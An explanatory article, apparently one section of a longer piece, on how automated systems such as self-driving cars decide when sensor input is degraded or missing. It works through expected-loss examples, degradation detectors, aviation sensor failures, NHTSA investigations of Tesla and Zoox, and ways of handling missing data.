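# Automated decisions in hazardous settings when information is degraded or incomplete

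## Hazardous decisions and the three ways their information falls short

Automated systems drive cars, help fly aircraft, monitor patients and direct search teams. They choose their actions based on sensor readings, maps, records and messages, any of which may be wrong, late or absent. Decision theory and safety engineering both address how a system should choose in these conditions when a bad choice can injure or kill someone, and how its makers can check its behaviour beforehand.

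An automated car approaches a dip in the road in thick fog, and its water sensor raises no alarm. The road may be dry, or the fog may have blinded the sensor. If the sensor transmits only when it detects water, the car's computer receives nothing in either case. A regular "sensor working" signal helps only in part, because it confirms that the sensor has power, not that it can detect water in these conditions. A program that treats the absence of an alarm as a dry road relies on the sensor being able to detect water through the fog, an assumption its designers may never have written down. Floodwater is a practical problem for such cars. NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), a letter from the US road safety regulator, acknowledges a recall of up to 3,791 driving systems made by the robotaxi company Waymo.

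### The parts of a decision

The *state* is the fact about the world that the right choice depends on, here the depth of the water. An *observation* is any information the system receives about that state, such as an alarm or a camera image. The *action set* is the list of options that the decision procedure compares, such as driving on or stopping. The *loss* is a number for how bad the result is when the system takes a given action in a given state.

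The *sensor model* is the assumed probability of each reading given each true state of the world. For any one state, the probabilities of all the possible readings add up to one, as the formal definition in *Risk-Averse Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (2021) requires, so "no alarm" has to count as a reading. It has some probability when the water is deep, and fog raises that probability. The *belief* is the set of probabilities that the system assigns to the possible states, given what it has observed. Before any observation, the belief is called the prior.

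Researchers join these parts in a model called the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. *Value-Function Approximations for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2011) defines the model by its states, actions and observations, the probability that an action moves the world from one state to another, the probability of each observation, and a reward for each outcome, which is a loss with its sign reversed. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and the action. The system acts, the world changes, a new observation arrives, and the system revises its belief by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. Because the system cannot observe the state directly, its plan has to be a rule that assigns an action to each belief, which *Active Inference Tree Search in Large POMDPs* (2021) calls a policy. The system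 does not need to store its full record of readings, because the belief already summarises the prior and every past observation. *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (2011) calls such a summary a "sufficient statistic".

### Degraded input, missing input and unlisted options

That result holds within the model, but in practice the sensor model may be wrong, a reading may never arrive, or there may be no good action available.

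*Degraded input* is data that arrives but is noisy, biased, frozen, late or otherwise less reliable than the system assumes. *Missing input* is data the decision needs that does not arrive. An *unlisted option* is an action that could be taken but is not in the set the system chooses from. The cases in this table are hypothetical everyday examples.

| | Driving | Medicine | Rescue |
|---|---|---|---|
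| Degraded input | Dirt on a camera lens blurs the lane markings | A fingertip oxygen sensor gives a false reading because the patient's hands are cold | A drone's thermal camera shows a sun-warmed rock that looks like a person |
| Missing input | A car loses its satellite position in a tunnel | An unconscious patient arrives with no record of allergies | A search team's radio drops out behind a ridge |
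| Unlisted option | A route planner compares two roads and omits a third that is open | A program compares two drugs for a symptom that would clear if the patient stopped taking another | Dispatch software ranks the ambulances and omits a fishing boat already beside the casualty |

*Ignorance*, i2Insights' general classification of the ways people fail to know things, divides error into distortion and incompleteness, which correspond to degraded and missing input. Distortion includes inaccuracy, such as believing a wallet holds $50 when it holds $20, and confusion, which means mistaking one thing for another. The oxygen sensor produces an inaccuracy, and when an operator mistakes the warm rock for a person, that is confusion. Incompleteness includes absence, or missing information, as when the doctor has no allergy record.

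The three shortfalls affect different parts of the decision. Degraded input makes the sensor model wrong, so the system calculates correctly from false assumptions and its belief can become far too confident. Missing input leaves the belief roughly unchanged, which is tolerable if the program records that nothing arrived, but dangerous if it fills the gap with the last value it received or a default such as "no water". An unlisted option can spoil a decision even when the belief is accurate, because the procedure returns the best action on its list even if that action is bad. Better sensors reduce the problems caused by degraded and missing input, but not those caused by unlisted options.

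Degraded and missing input can be hard to distinguish from inside the system. The silent water alarm is degraded input if the sensor measured the road and wrongly found no water, but missing input if fog prevented any measurement. The car may also face both problems at once while its action set lacks the sensible action, such as reversing to the last junction.

Engineers can use past operation to estimate how often natural faults such as fog, wear and loose cables occur, because these faults do not adapt to the system's defences. A deliberate attacker chooses the moment and kind of corruption that will do most harm, so past frequencies are a poor guide to the next attack.

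### What hazard adds

A program that recommends films also works with poor data and a limited list, but its mistakes do little harm. Hazardous settings differ first in the size of the possible losses, and some mistakes are much worse than others. A needless stop delays a journey, while driving into deep water can drown the passengers. A system should therefore not simply act on the most likely state, and it may be right to stop even when the water is probably shallow.

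Some losses are also irreversible. A car that stops unnecessarily can set off again once it has better information, but later readings can't help a car that is already afloat. Stopping therefore has some extra value, because the car can still drive on later. A table of losses for a single moment omits that value unless the designer adds it.

Hazardous decisions must also be made quickly. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which sets the rules for approving fully automated vehicles in the European Union, separates driving functions by how long they take. Operational functions, such as braking to avoid an emerging hazard, take milliseconds. Tactical functions, such as choosing a lane or overtaking, take seconds. If a remote operator took half a minute to answer, the answer would come too late for either, unless the car had first slowed down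 or stopped.

Stopping also carries risk, and the risk varies greatly between settings. An infusion pump that detects a fault can usually stop and sound an alarm, because the patient can tolerate the interruption until a nurse comes. A car that stops in a fast lane in fog may be struck from behind, and an aircraft cannot stop in the air. Designers should therefore treat stopping as one of the possible actions, with its own expected loss.

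Information can fall short even when nothing malfunctions. The European Commission regulation uses "functional safety" for protection against malfunctions and "operational safety" for protection against hazards that arise without a system fault, including missed detections, fog and rain. A manufacturer could show that every component of a car works as specified and still have done nothing about missed detections. The regulation allows some risk, and defines unreasonable risk as an overall level higher than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. Excessive caution is therefore hard to defend as automatically safe, since a car that keeps stopping in traffic creates risks of its own.

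### A car facing water of unknown depth

The car in the fog can serve as a worked example, with numbers invented for illustration. The water is either deep or shallow, with a dry road counted as shallow. The car can proceed or stop, and its prior probability of deep water is 0.05.

| Action | Loss if the water is shallow | Loss if the water is deep |
|---|---:|---:|
| Proceed | 0 | 1000 |
| Stop | 20 | 20 |

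Let *p* be the probability that the water is deep. The expected loss of an action is the loss in each state multiplied by the probability of that state, added up:

Expected loss of proceeding = 0 × (1 − *p*) + 1000 × *p* = 1000*p*

Expected loss of stopping = 20 × (1 − *p*) + 20 × *p* = 20

Stopping is better when 1000*p* is greater than 20, that is, when *p* is greater than 0.02. At exactly 0.02, the two actions are equally good.

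At the prior of 0.05, proceeding has an expected loss of 50 and stopping has a loss of 20, so the car should stop even though the water is shallow nineteen times out of twenty. Proceeding is justified only if new evidence brings the probability of deep water below 0.02. Whether a silent alarm lowers it that far depends on how often the sensor fails to detect deep water, in fog as well as in clear air.

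The threshold can also be calculated from the differences between the losses. If the water is shallow, the loss from stopping is 20 greater than the loss from proceeding. If the water is deep, the loss from proceeding is 980 greater than the loss from stopping. The threshold is the extra loss from a needless stop divided by the sum of the two differences, or 20 / (20 + 980) = 0.02. It depends only on the losses, and the sensor evidence is used only to determine whether the probability of deep water is above or below it.

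The losses therefore deserve as much scrutiny as the sensor, since they can change the decision even when the sensor readings are identical. Suppose the car can stop only in a fast lane, which raises the loss from stopping from 20 to 100. The threshold rises to 0.10, and at the prior of 0.05 the car should now proceed, with an expected loss of 50 against 100 for stopping. Suppose instead that the loss from stopping is still 20 but the loss from deep water is 10,000. The threshold falls to 0.002, and the car needs much stronger evidence before it drives on.

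Setting the losses at 1000 for driving into deep water and 20 for a needless stop also involves a moral judgement, that one such drive is as bad as fifty needless stops. Someone who thinks no number of delays can offset a death will reject that ratio, and perhaps any attempt to measure both on one scale. The practical reply is that any car that sometimes proceeds and sometimes stops implies some ratio, and people can at least challenge one that is written down. This is a good reason to write the losses down, but it doesn't settle what they should be.

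### Operational design domain and minimal risk condition

Manufacturers design an automated car to work only under certain conditions, called its operational design domain (ODD). Under the 2022 wording of the European Commission regulation, these conditions can include limits on environment, geography and time of day, and the presence or absence of certain traffic or road features. The U.S. House of Representatives' discussion draft of the *SELF DRIVE Act* (2026) defines the term in almost the same words.

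A manufacturer might exclude dense fog or flooded roads from the domain. The exclusion protects people only if the car can detect that it has left the domain, and it must do this with inputs that the fog may already have degraded.

The minimal risk condition is the stable, stopped state that an automated vehicle should reach when it cannot or should not continue its trip. The European Commission regulation describes it as a state that reduces the risk of a crash. BSI's *Minimal risk condition* (2023), an entry in the British standards body's vocabulary, lists reasons a trip might end this way, including mechanical breakdown, failure of the driving system, departure from the operational design domain, and a human driver who does not respond to a request to take over. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022), in its account of the standard from the engineering body SAE, takes the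 term to cover both where the vehicle stops and what it does while stopped.

The definitions do not guarantee that the risk is "minimal". Under proposed guidance for the United Nations rules, as summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, the vehicle should be fully stopped with its parking brake on. The guidance gives examples of where it might stop, including its own lane, the shoulder, a place off the highway and the nearest parking spot, which are not equally safe. In the worked example, a loss of 20 for stopping corresponds to somewhere like a lay-by, and the figure of 100 is closer to a stop in the lane.

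The vocabulary is also changing. The UN guidance uses the term "mitigated" risk condition, a more modest claim than "minimal". A drafting proposal of May 2026, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), replaces "minimal risk manoeuvre" with that term in part of the draft regulation. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that the UN's vehicle standards forum approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems in June. The EU has also amended its own regulation, adapting several definitions partly to align with the UN framework, according to a recital reproduced by Europalov, a Norwegian website on EU law. "Minimal risk condition" remains the more familiar term, and the older definitions share its core meaning of a stable stop that lowers the risk.

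The designer of such a system first has to make it detect degraded inputs, estimate the state from the remaining information, and choose an action even when the probabilities are themselves uncertain. Before acting, the system may need to request a particular piece of information or hand the decision to a person. The designer then has to account for the possibility that the best option is missing from the list, and prepare a fallback action for when normal operation is no longer safe. In the stress test that follows, testers deliberately introduce these faults and gaps, score the system's behavior, and decide whether it passes.

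## Detecting that an input has degraded

A *degradation detector* is a component that checks whether inputs, such as the silent water alarm of the car in the fog, are still good enough to rely on. It has no access to the water's true depth, so it checks for signs of trouble in the readings themselves, in other sensors, or in the gap between what the system predicted and what it observed. Most systems combine several checks because each misses faults that another might catch. The numbers for the car in the fog are again invented for illustration.

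### Range and rate limits

A range check rejects any reading outside the sensor's output range or outside the values that can occur where it is used. A depth gauge on a car's bumper has failed if it reports minus 30 centimetres, or 40 metres of water on a village road. A rate check compares each reading with the previous one and rejects changes that are too fast to be physically possible. If the gauge takes ten readings a second and the car is moving at walking pace, the water cannot deepen by a metre between readings.

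Both checks take a few lines of code and respond almost at once, but they miss every fault that produces a believable value. A muddy gauge that reports 5 centimetres in 60 centimetres of water passes both, and so does a gauge that drifts by a millimetre a minute. The limits must also leave room for real extremes. A range check that engineers have tuned on dry roads may reject the true reading in a flood, just when the car needs it.

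### Frozen and late values

A frozen sensor keeps sending the same value after the quantity it measures has changed. Healthy sensors usually show some random variation, so a long run of identical readings is suspicious. The designer has to decide how long a run to allow. Suppose a healthy gauge sends ten readings a second, and each has a 0.3 chance of exactly repeating the last one, independently of the others. An alarm triggered by ten identical readings will go off falsely about twelve times a day. Waiting for fifteen cuts the false alarms to about one a month but delays detection of a real freeze by half a second.

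If each message carries a time stamp showing when the measurement was taken, the program can calculate the measurement's age and reject it if it is too old. This check fails if the sensor puts a new time stamp on an old measurement, or if its clock is wrong.

The frozen-value check doesn't work for the water alarm, because the alarm correctly sends the same "no water" signal for months on dry roads. Engineers can instead build in a self-test, where the sensor sends a small known signal through its measuring element and checks the response. This tests more than a "sensor working" signal does, but it detects fog only if the test signal passes through it.

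### Comparison and voting among redundant sensors

With two sensors that measure the same quantity, a program can raise an alarm when they differ by more than their normal errors would explain, but it can't tell which is wrong. With three, it can take the middle value, which stays within the range of the good readings even if one sensor fails completely. In general, the middle value of 2*f* + 1 sensors stays within that range when up to *f* of them are faulty.

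The Boeing 737 MAX airliner had two angle-of-attack sensors, small vanes that measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. A flight-control function called MCAS automatically pushed the nose down when this angle appeared too high, but it used only one vane on each flight. In October 2018, the vane in use on a Lion Air flight read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS repeatedly forced the nose down until the aircraft hit the sea, killing all 189 people on board. In March 2019, a false reading from a single vane triggered MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, which crashed and killed 157 people.

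A range check might well have accepted the Lion Air reading, because the error was a steady offset and many of the resulting angles were within an aircraft's reach. The Ethiopian fault was easier to detect because the vane's reading rose to about 75 degrees in under a second while the other vane stayed near 15. Comparing the two vanes would have exposed both faults. Boeing had designed a warning for disagreement between the vanes, but its software enabled the warning only on aircraft with an optional display, which most of the fleet lacked. Even a working warning would not have stopped MCAS from acting on the false reading.

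Boeing's revised 737 MAX software, which the US Federal Aviation Administration approved in November 2020, compares the readings from both angle-of-attack vanes and switches off MCAS, the automatic nose-down function, when they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. Two sensors are enough because pilots can fly the aircraft without MCAS. If they could not, the designers would need a third source to determine which vane was wrong.

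Voting also assumes that sensors fail independently. If each of three cameras independently fails on one drive in a hundred, at least two will fail together on about three drives in 10,000. If fog also blinds all three on one drive in a thousand, that shared fault is more than three times as likely, and adding two more cameras would not reduce its probability. The blinded cameras would also agree, so comparing them would not reveal the fault.

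When redundant sensors share a fault, a system that compares their readings can reject the one that still works. In November 2008 an Airbus A320 crashed off Perpignan in France during a check flight, killing all seven people on board. French investigators found that water had frozen inside two of the aircraft's three angle-of-attack sensors and blocked them at similar values. The flight computers rejected the third sensor, which was working, because its readings differed from those of the other two.

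Engineers reduce this risk by combining sensors that work on different physical principles. Radar, for example, passes through fog that blocks a camera's view. These sensors can still share a power supply, a clock, a mounting bracket or a piece of software, so the designer has to look for common causes of failure along the whole path from the sensor to the decision.

### Testing a reading against a prediction

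Many systems keep a running estimate of the situation with a program called a filter, which predicts the next reading before it arrives. The difference between the reading and the prediction is the *residual*. A residual of 30 centimetres may be alarming or trivial, depending on how precise the prediction and the sensor are, so engineers divide its square by the variance they expect it to have:

Normalised squared residual = (reading − prediction)² / *S*

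Here *S* is the variance of the prediction plus the variance of the sensor's noise. When a sensor returns several quantities at once, *S* becomes a matrix and the formula becomes **r**ᵀ*S*⁻¹**r**, where **r** is the list of residuals. If the model is right and the errors are normally distributed, the result follows a chi-square distribution with as many degrees of freedom as there are quantities. The designer chooses an acceptable false-alarm rate and looks up the threshold in a standard table.

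| Quantities measured | Threshold for 5% false alarms | For 1% | For 0.1% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 3.84 | 6.63 | 10.83 |
| 2 | 5.99 | 9.21 | 13.82 |
| 3 | 7.81 | 11.34 | 16.27 |

Suppose the filter predicts water 20 centimetres deep with a standard deviation of 6 centimetres, and the gauge's noise has a standard deviation of 8 centimetres. In metres, *S* is 0.06² + 0.08² = 0.01. A reading of 50 centimetres gives a test statistic of 0.30² / 0.01 = 9. This exceeds the 1% threshold of 6.63, so the detector raises an alarm, but it would not at the 0.1% threshold.

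At ten readings a second, a 1% false-alarm rate means a false alarm every ten seconds on average. Designers therefore often add up the results over a window. The sum of ten independent results follows a chi-square distribution with ten degrees of freedom, for which the 1% threshold is 23.2. Summing also catches smaller faults. If each residual carries a constant error of 1.5 standard deviations, a single reading crosses its 1% threshold only about one time in seven, while the ten-reading sum averages 32.5 and usually exceeds 23.2. Filling the window delays detection by about a second.

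The main weakness of the test is that it can miss slow drift, because the filter follows the faulty sensor. With the variances above, the filter moves its estimate roughly a third of the way towards each new reading. If the gauge drifts by a millimetre per reading, the drift adds only about 3 millimetres to the residual, which is far too little for the test to detect, yet after a hundred seconds the gauge is a metre out. Fog that thickens slowly can have a similar effect on a camera if the filter has no other source.

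The test may also reject a correct reading. If the filter wrongly estimates that the road is dry, an accurate report of deep water produces a large residual. A program that discards the report as a fault will keep that estimate, and its confidence in it will grow as it discards more reports. A large residual shows only that the model and the sensor disagree, so the system needs other evidence to determine which is wrong.

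### Learned detectors of unfamiliar inputs

Camera images taken in fog or glare usually still have valid pixel values, so the detector has to distinguish a poor image from a good image of a dull scene. Engineers usually train a program to do this. Some train a classifier on images that people have labelled as foggy, dusty, dazzled or clear. Others use only images of ordinary driving and measure how much each new image differs from them, for example by comparing the numerical summaries a neural network produces for each image, or by measuring the error when a network compresses and reconstructs the image. In each case the designer sets a cutoff above which the system treats the image as degraded.

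A classifier is likely to miss conditions that were not in its training examples. A detector of unfamiliar images has a different weakness, because an image's familiarity does not show whether it is reliable. If the training images include thousands taken in low sun, the detector will not flag glare, even when it hides a stopped lorry. It may flag a carnival float that the camera has captured clearly. The driving network's confidence is also a weak guide, because neural networks often assign high confidence to their answers about images unlike any in their training data.

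These detectors also usually use the same camera as the program they are meant to protect. One way around this is to check for objects that should be visible. If the map shows a road sign 100 metres ahead and the system can't detect it in the camera image, visibility is probably below 100 metres. A single missing sign is weak evidence, because it may have fallen down or be hidden behind a van, but several in a row are hard to explain except by poor visibility.

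In June 2026, an unoccupied Zoox robotaxi encountered heavy smoke that hid an active fire scene with no cones around it, according to Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026). The vehicle entered the scene, braked hard while trying to steer away, and stopped. It then reversed with guidance from a remote operator. Zoox found no injuries and no similar event, but recalled the software, which might not detect and respond to heavy smoke, on all 105 affected vehicles. It strengthened its existing measures for keeping vehicles away from active fires and released updated software on 15 July.

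According to NHTSA's *ADS Software May Fail to Detect and Respond to Heavy Smoke* (2026), the defect in Zoox's vehicles raises the risk of a crash or of obstructing first responders. The agency had recently called on the industry to improve how its vehicles respond to emergencies, according to Campbell's *Zoox Issues Software Recall Because Its Robotaxis May Be Confused By Smoke* (2026). Zoox left the cause of the defect blank in its report, so outsiders cannot tell whether the sensors failed to register the smoke or the software failed to treat it as a reason to slow down. The vehicles carry laser and radar sensors as well as cameras, so a mixture of sensors was evidently not enough. Some component must still determine from their readings that visibility is poor.

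### Missed faults and false alarms

Every check described here has a threshold, and adjusting it to miss fewer degraded inputs causes more false alarms, and vice versa. Suppose fog or glare blinds a camera during one minute of driving in every thousand. Over 100,000 minutes, the camera is blind for 100 minutes and clear for 99,900. The table compares two threshold settings for a hypothetical detector.

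| | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---:|---:|
| Blind minutes detected | 99 | 95 |
| Blind minutes missed | 1 | 5 |
| False alarms | 999 | 100 |
| Share of alarms that are genuine | 9% | 49% |

The low threshold detects 99% of blind minutes and gives false alarms in only 1% of clear ones, but ten of every eleven alarms are false because clear minutes are so much more common. The high threshold misses four more blind minutes but avoids about 900 false alarms, so the low threshold is better only if missing one blind minute is worse than about 225 false alarms.

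In the water example, driving into deep water counted as much as fifty needless stops. With that weighting, the high threshold would be better even if every missed minute ended in deep water and every false alarm caused a needless stop. Someone who gives a death a much greater weight would choose the low threshold. The calculation also leaves out how false alarms affect drivers. Once drivers have learned that most alerts mean nothing, they may respond slowly to a real one or switch the system off, and the low threshold then protects them less than its detection rate suggests.

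The best solution is a detector that raises fewer false alarms and also misses fewer degraded inputs. This usually requires better sensors or data collected over a longer period, and a moving car may not have time to wait for more data.

### The time budget

A driver or an automated system that sees an obstacle first takes some time to respond, during which the car continues at full speed. The car then needs a further distance to brake. It can stop in time only if both distances fit within the range of visibility:

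*vt* + *v*² / 2*a* = *d*

Here *v* is the speed, *t* the response time, *a* the braking deceleration and *d* the visibility. Solving for the highest safe speed gives:

*v* = −*at* + √(*a*²*t*² + 2*ad*)

If visibility is 60 metres, a car that responds in 0.5 seconds and brakes at 6 m/s² can travel at up to 24 m/s, or about 86 km/h, and still stop before reaching an obstacle. It covers 12 metres before it brakes and 48 metres while braking. If a person has to respond instead and takes 2.5 seconds, the highest safe speed falls to about 15.7 m/s, or 57 km/h. At 24 m/s, that person would cover all 60 metres before braking and hit the obstacle at full speed. Another second of delay, perhaps because the system was slow to raise an alert, lowers the limit to about 13.1 m/s.

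A wet road that reduces braking to 4 m/s² also lowers the limit for a half-second response from 24 to 20 m/s.

These limits apply to a car whose system has already detected that visibility is only 60 metres. A car that enters fog at 30 m/s has to slow down first. At a gentle 2 m/s², slowing to 24 m/s takes 3 seconds and 81 metres. If the system detects the fog only when visibility has fallen to 60 metres, the car will spend those 3 seconds driving too fast to stop within the visible distance. Hard braking would shorten this period, but the vehicle behind could hit the car.

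The delays before braking add up, and a designer can measure each one separately. In NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter of 2 July, the regulator asked Tesla to do this for Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver-assistance system that the driver must supervise. It wanted to know the time between:

- an obscurity first coming into view and the system recognising the reduced visibility
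- that recognition and the system's decision to stay engaged or disengage
- the initial detection and any alert to the driver
- the alert and the system's disengagement.

The letter also covers any braking, slowing or steering at or before disengagement. The second and third intervals both start at detection, so adding all four would count some of the time twice. The table gives invented times for a car travelling at 24 m/s.

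| Event | Time since the fog came into view | Distance travelled |
|---|---:|---:|
| The system recognises the fog | 1.0 s | 24 m |
| The system decides to disengage | 1.5 s | 36 m |
| The driver receives an alert | 2.0 s | 48 m |
| The driver brakes, which disengages the system | 4.5 s | 108 m |

The car then needs another 48 metres to stop, for a total of 156 metres. If it had braked by itself as soon as it recognised the fog, it would have stopped after 72 metres. The driver accounts for more than half of the time before braking, and 2.5 seconds is optimistic for someone who has stopped watching the road. Whether the car should hand over to a person at all in so short a time is a separate decision.

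A count of correct detections does not show how long each detection took. If a detector reports fog half a second before impact, the count still includes that alert as a success. Testers should count a detection as a success only if it leaves enough time for the response the system needs. They should also report the slowest cases, because an average delay of one second can include a few delays of ten seconds.

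### The investigation of Tesla's degradation detector

NHTSA's investigation of Tesla, which began on 17 October 2024, focuses on late alerts. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) lists four crashes in which a Tesla using FSD had entered an area where conditions such as sun glare, fog or airborne dust reduced visibility. One car struck and killed a pedestrian, and another crash involved a reported injury. The preliminary evaluation (PE24031) covered about 2.4 million vehicles.

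NHTSA closed the evaluation on 18 March 2026 and opened a more detailed engineering analysis, EA26002. By then it had identified nine crashes, one of them fatal. Its closing summary, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), reports that in the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired its cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before impact. Tesla's responses also revealed further crashes in similar conditions, and in each, FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

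FSD relies on cameras alone. Tesla began moving away from combining them with radar in mid-2021, and introduced its degradation detector at that time. The change removed a sensor that works on a different principle, which the software could have used to check the cameras. In its July letter, NHTSA asks for everything connected with an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us", which the agency considers relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system.

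Tesla began developing an update to the detector on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash of November 2023. Tesla concluded that the update, if installed, might have affected three of the nine crashes, though this does not mean it would have prevented them. Tesla saw no clear benefit in the other six. As of March 2026, NHTSA did not yet know when Tesla had released the update or which vehicles had it.

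Tesla has made much stronger claims in public. In April 2025 it said that a technique it calls direct photon counting eliminates camera degradation in glare. Even if this is correct, fog and dust are a different problem, because they scatter or block light before it reaches the camera. In its letter, NHTSA quotes a Tesla post claiming that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions" and asks whether this is accurate. NHTSA also notes that Tesla tells drivers on its website, in smaller print, that they must actively supervise the system and that it does not make the car autonomous.

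Several of NHTSA's questions concern the balance between missed faults and false alarms. The agency asked for the number of correct and incorrect results from two versions of the detector, their cutoffs, and the number of training examples showing fog, glare or dust. It asked what Tesla had done since April 2023 to reduce false detections and the needless braking they cause, and whether the changes had made the system miss more real cases. It also asked why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. A quieter alert makes false alarms less annoying, but drivers are more likely to overlook a genuine warning.

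The nine crashes justify the investigation, but the detector's failure rate can't be calculated from them because nobody has published how often it worked. NHTSA has only now requested monthly mileage for each driving mode. It also believes that crashes may have been under-reported, because Tesla said that limits in its data and labelling had prevented the company from identifying them consistently. In the summary opening its engineering analysis, which has the same title and date as the closing summary, NHTSA put the number of vehicles at 3,203,754 and said that it would examine six more recent incidents.

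NHTSA must complete an engineering analysis before it can seek a recall, according to KSL's *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes*. Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026, but on 6 August NHTSA extended the deadline for the question about false detections to 23 September, because Tesla needed more time to find its studies of whether the changes had worked. A Digital Trends article written after a separate Tesla crash on 13 October still treated the investigation as open.

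Tesla began releasing version 15 of FSD in November. In the release notes, reproduced in Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026), Tesla claims better speed handling in bad weather and better avoidance of deep standing water. Both would help a car approaching a flooded dip, but only if its cameras can see the water. Tesla also describes driver monitoring as less strict in the higher-speed driving profiles, where the car travels farthest before a slow driver responds to an alert.

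## Estimating the situation from partial or unreliable data

When a degradation detector detects fog, the car must still estimate the probability of deep water before choosing whether to proceed or stop. That probability depends on the sensor's reading and on how well the sensor works in the current conditions. The numbers for the car are again invented for illustration.

### The same silence in clear air and in fog

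Bayes' rule gives the probability of deep water after a silent alarm:

P(deep | silence) = P(silence | deep) × P(deep) / P(silence)

The vertical bar means "given". Silence can occur in either the deep or the shallow case, so P(silence) equals P(silence | deep) × P(deep) + P(silence | shallow) × P(shallow).

In clear air, the sensor raises an alarm for 95% of deep water and 2% of shallow water. In fog, it detects only 50% of deep water, while its false alarm rate stays at 2%. The prior probability of deep water is still 0.05.

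| Step | Clear air | Fog |
|---|---:|---:|
| Probability of silence if the water is deep | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Deep and silent (multiply by 0.05) | 0.0025 | 0.0250 |
| Probability of silence if the water is shallow | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Shallow and silent (multiply by 0.95) | 0.9310 | 0.9310 |
| Total probability of silence | 0.9335 | 0.9560 |
| Probability of deep water, given silence | 0.27% | 2.6% |
| Expected loss of proceeding | 2.7 | 26 |

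Stopping has a loss of 20, so the car should proceed in clear air and stop in fog, even though the sensor reading is the same in both. A program that used the clear-air sensor model in fog would underestimate the risk almost tenfold and drive on.

A second reading may not help. If the same bank of fog blocks both measurements, the second silence adds no information and the probability of deep water stays at 2.6%. If the car treats the two silences as independent evidence anyway, it calculates a probability of 1.4%, which is below the 2% threshold, and proceeds.

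### When the sensor's quality is unknown

An automated car often cannot determine whether fog has impaired one of its sensors. *Sensor Validation Using Dynamic Belief Networks* (2013) adds a hidden variable to the model to represent whether the sensor is working or defective. Designers can base the variable's initial probabilities on past failures, and the system then estimates the states of the world and the sensor together.

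Let *q* be the probability that fog has impaired the water sensor, and assume for now that this is independent of the water's depth. The probability of silence over deep water is a weighted average of the two cases:

P(silence | deep) = 0.05 × (1 − *q*) + 0.50 × *q* = 0.05 + 0.45*q*

Over shallow water it is 0.98 either way. Bayes' rule then gives:

P(deep | silence) = 0.05 × (0.05 + 0.45*q*) / [0.05 × (0.05 + 0.45*q*) + 0.931]

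This reaches the 0.02 threshold when 0.05 × (0.05 + 0.45*q*) equals 0.019, so 0.05 + 0.45*q* = 0.38 and *q* is about 0.73. The car should proceed if *q* is below that value and stop if it is above.

The detector should therefore report its probability of fog, *q*, and not just a yes or no. If it declared fog whenever *q* exceeded 0.5, the car would stop at *q* = 0.6, even though the probability of deep water there is only 1.7% and proceeding has the lower expected loss. If nobody can justify a particular value of *q*, the car needs a different decision rule, which the next section covers.

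The independence assumption is also doubtful, because wet weather can bring both fog and floods. Suppose fog impairs the sensor with probability 0.8 where the water is deep and 0.5 where it is shallow. The overall probability is then about 0.52, and using that in the formula gives a 1.5% chance of deep water. But the formula should use 0.8, because only the sensor's performance over deep water matters here. The chance of deep water is then 2.2%, and the car should stop.

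### Why a value is missing

Silence has so far counted as a reading. If no reading arrives at all, the right response depends on why. The usual classification of reasons comes from the statistician Donald Rubin, who published its foundations in 1976. *Compatibility of Missing Data Handling Methods* (2025) defines its three mechanisms by what the probability of a gap depends on:

- **Missing completely at random:** it depends on neither observed nor unobserved data. A burst of radio interference wipes out a rescue team's position report, wherever the team happens to be.
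- **Missing at random:** it depends only on observed data. A search drone switches off its thermal camera when its battery is low, and its log records the battery level. Among flights with the same battery level, a gap is no more likely when there is a casualty below.
- **Missing not at random:** it depends on unobserved data, often the missing value itself. A flood sweeps away the gauge that should have measured it.

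Designers cannot tell from the recorded data whether values are missing at random or not at random, because testing this would require the missing values. They have to judge from how the gaps arise.

When data are not missing at random, the gap itself can be evidence about the danger. *Prediction with Missing Data* (Catoire, Genuer and Proust-Lima, 2026) gives the example of a patient who may have a brain injury. Staff ask whether the patient takes blood thinners, but a badly injured patient may be unable to answer, so a missing answer raises the estimated probability of a brain injury.

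In data from 678 trauma patients in Bordeaux, information on low blood oxygen was missing for 32.7% of patients with severe injuries and 13.7% of the others. The counts imply that 40% of patients with missing oxygen data had severe injuries, compared with about 18% of patients with a recorded value, whether their oxygen was low or not. For these patients, whether the value was missing was far more informative about injury severity than the value itself.

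Missing data can also be a sign that nothing is wrong. *Methods for Addressing Missingness in Electronic Health Record Data* (Digitale, Franzon and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a doctor who does not order a lactate test because they expect a normal result. Catoire and colleagues suggest that staff may skip oxygen measurements in patients who look stable, yet in Bordeaux the gaps were more common among the severely injured. Designers therefore need data to learn whether a missing value indicates lower or higher risk.

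In hospital records, the absence of a test is often informative. Agniel, Kohane and Weber, in *Biases in electronic health record data*, studied 272 common laboratory tests among 669,452 patients in Boston. For 233 of them, whether a doctor had ordered the test was associated with three-year survival, regardless of the result.

### Four ways to handle a gap

Suppose the water sensor normally sends a message whether or not it detects water, but no message arrives in clear air. Deep water short-circuits the sensor 30% of the time, and other faults block the message on 1% of shallow roads. The four common ways of treating a missing message lead to very different beliefs about how deep the water is.

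| Treatment | Probability of deep water | Action |
|---|---:|---|
| Drop the incomplete case | No estimate | None |
| Fill in the most likely message, "no alarm" | 0.27% | Proceed |
| Average over plausible messages | 5% | Stop |
| Model the gap | 61% | Stop |

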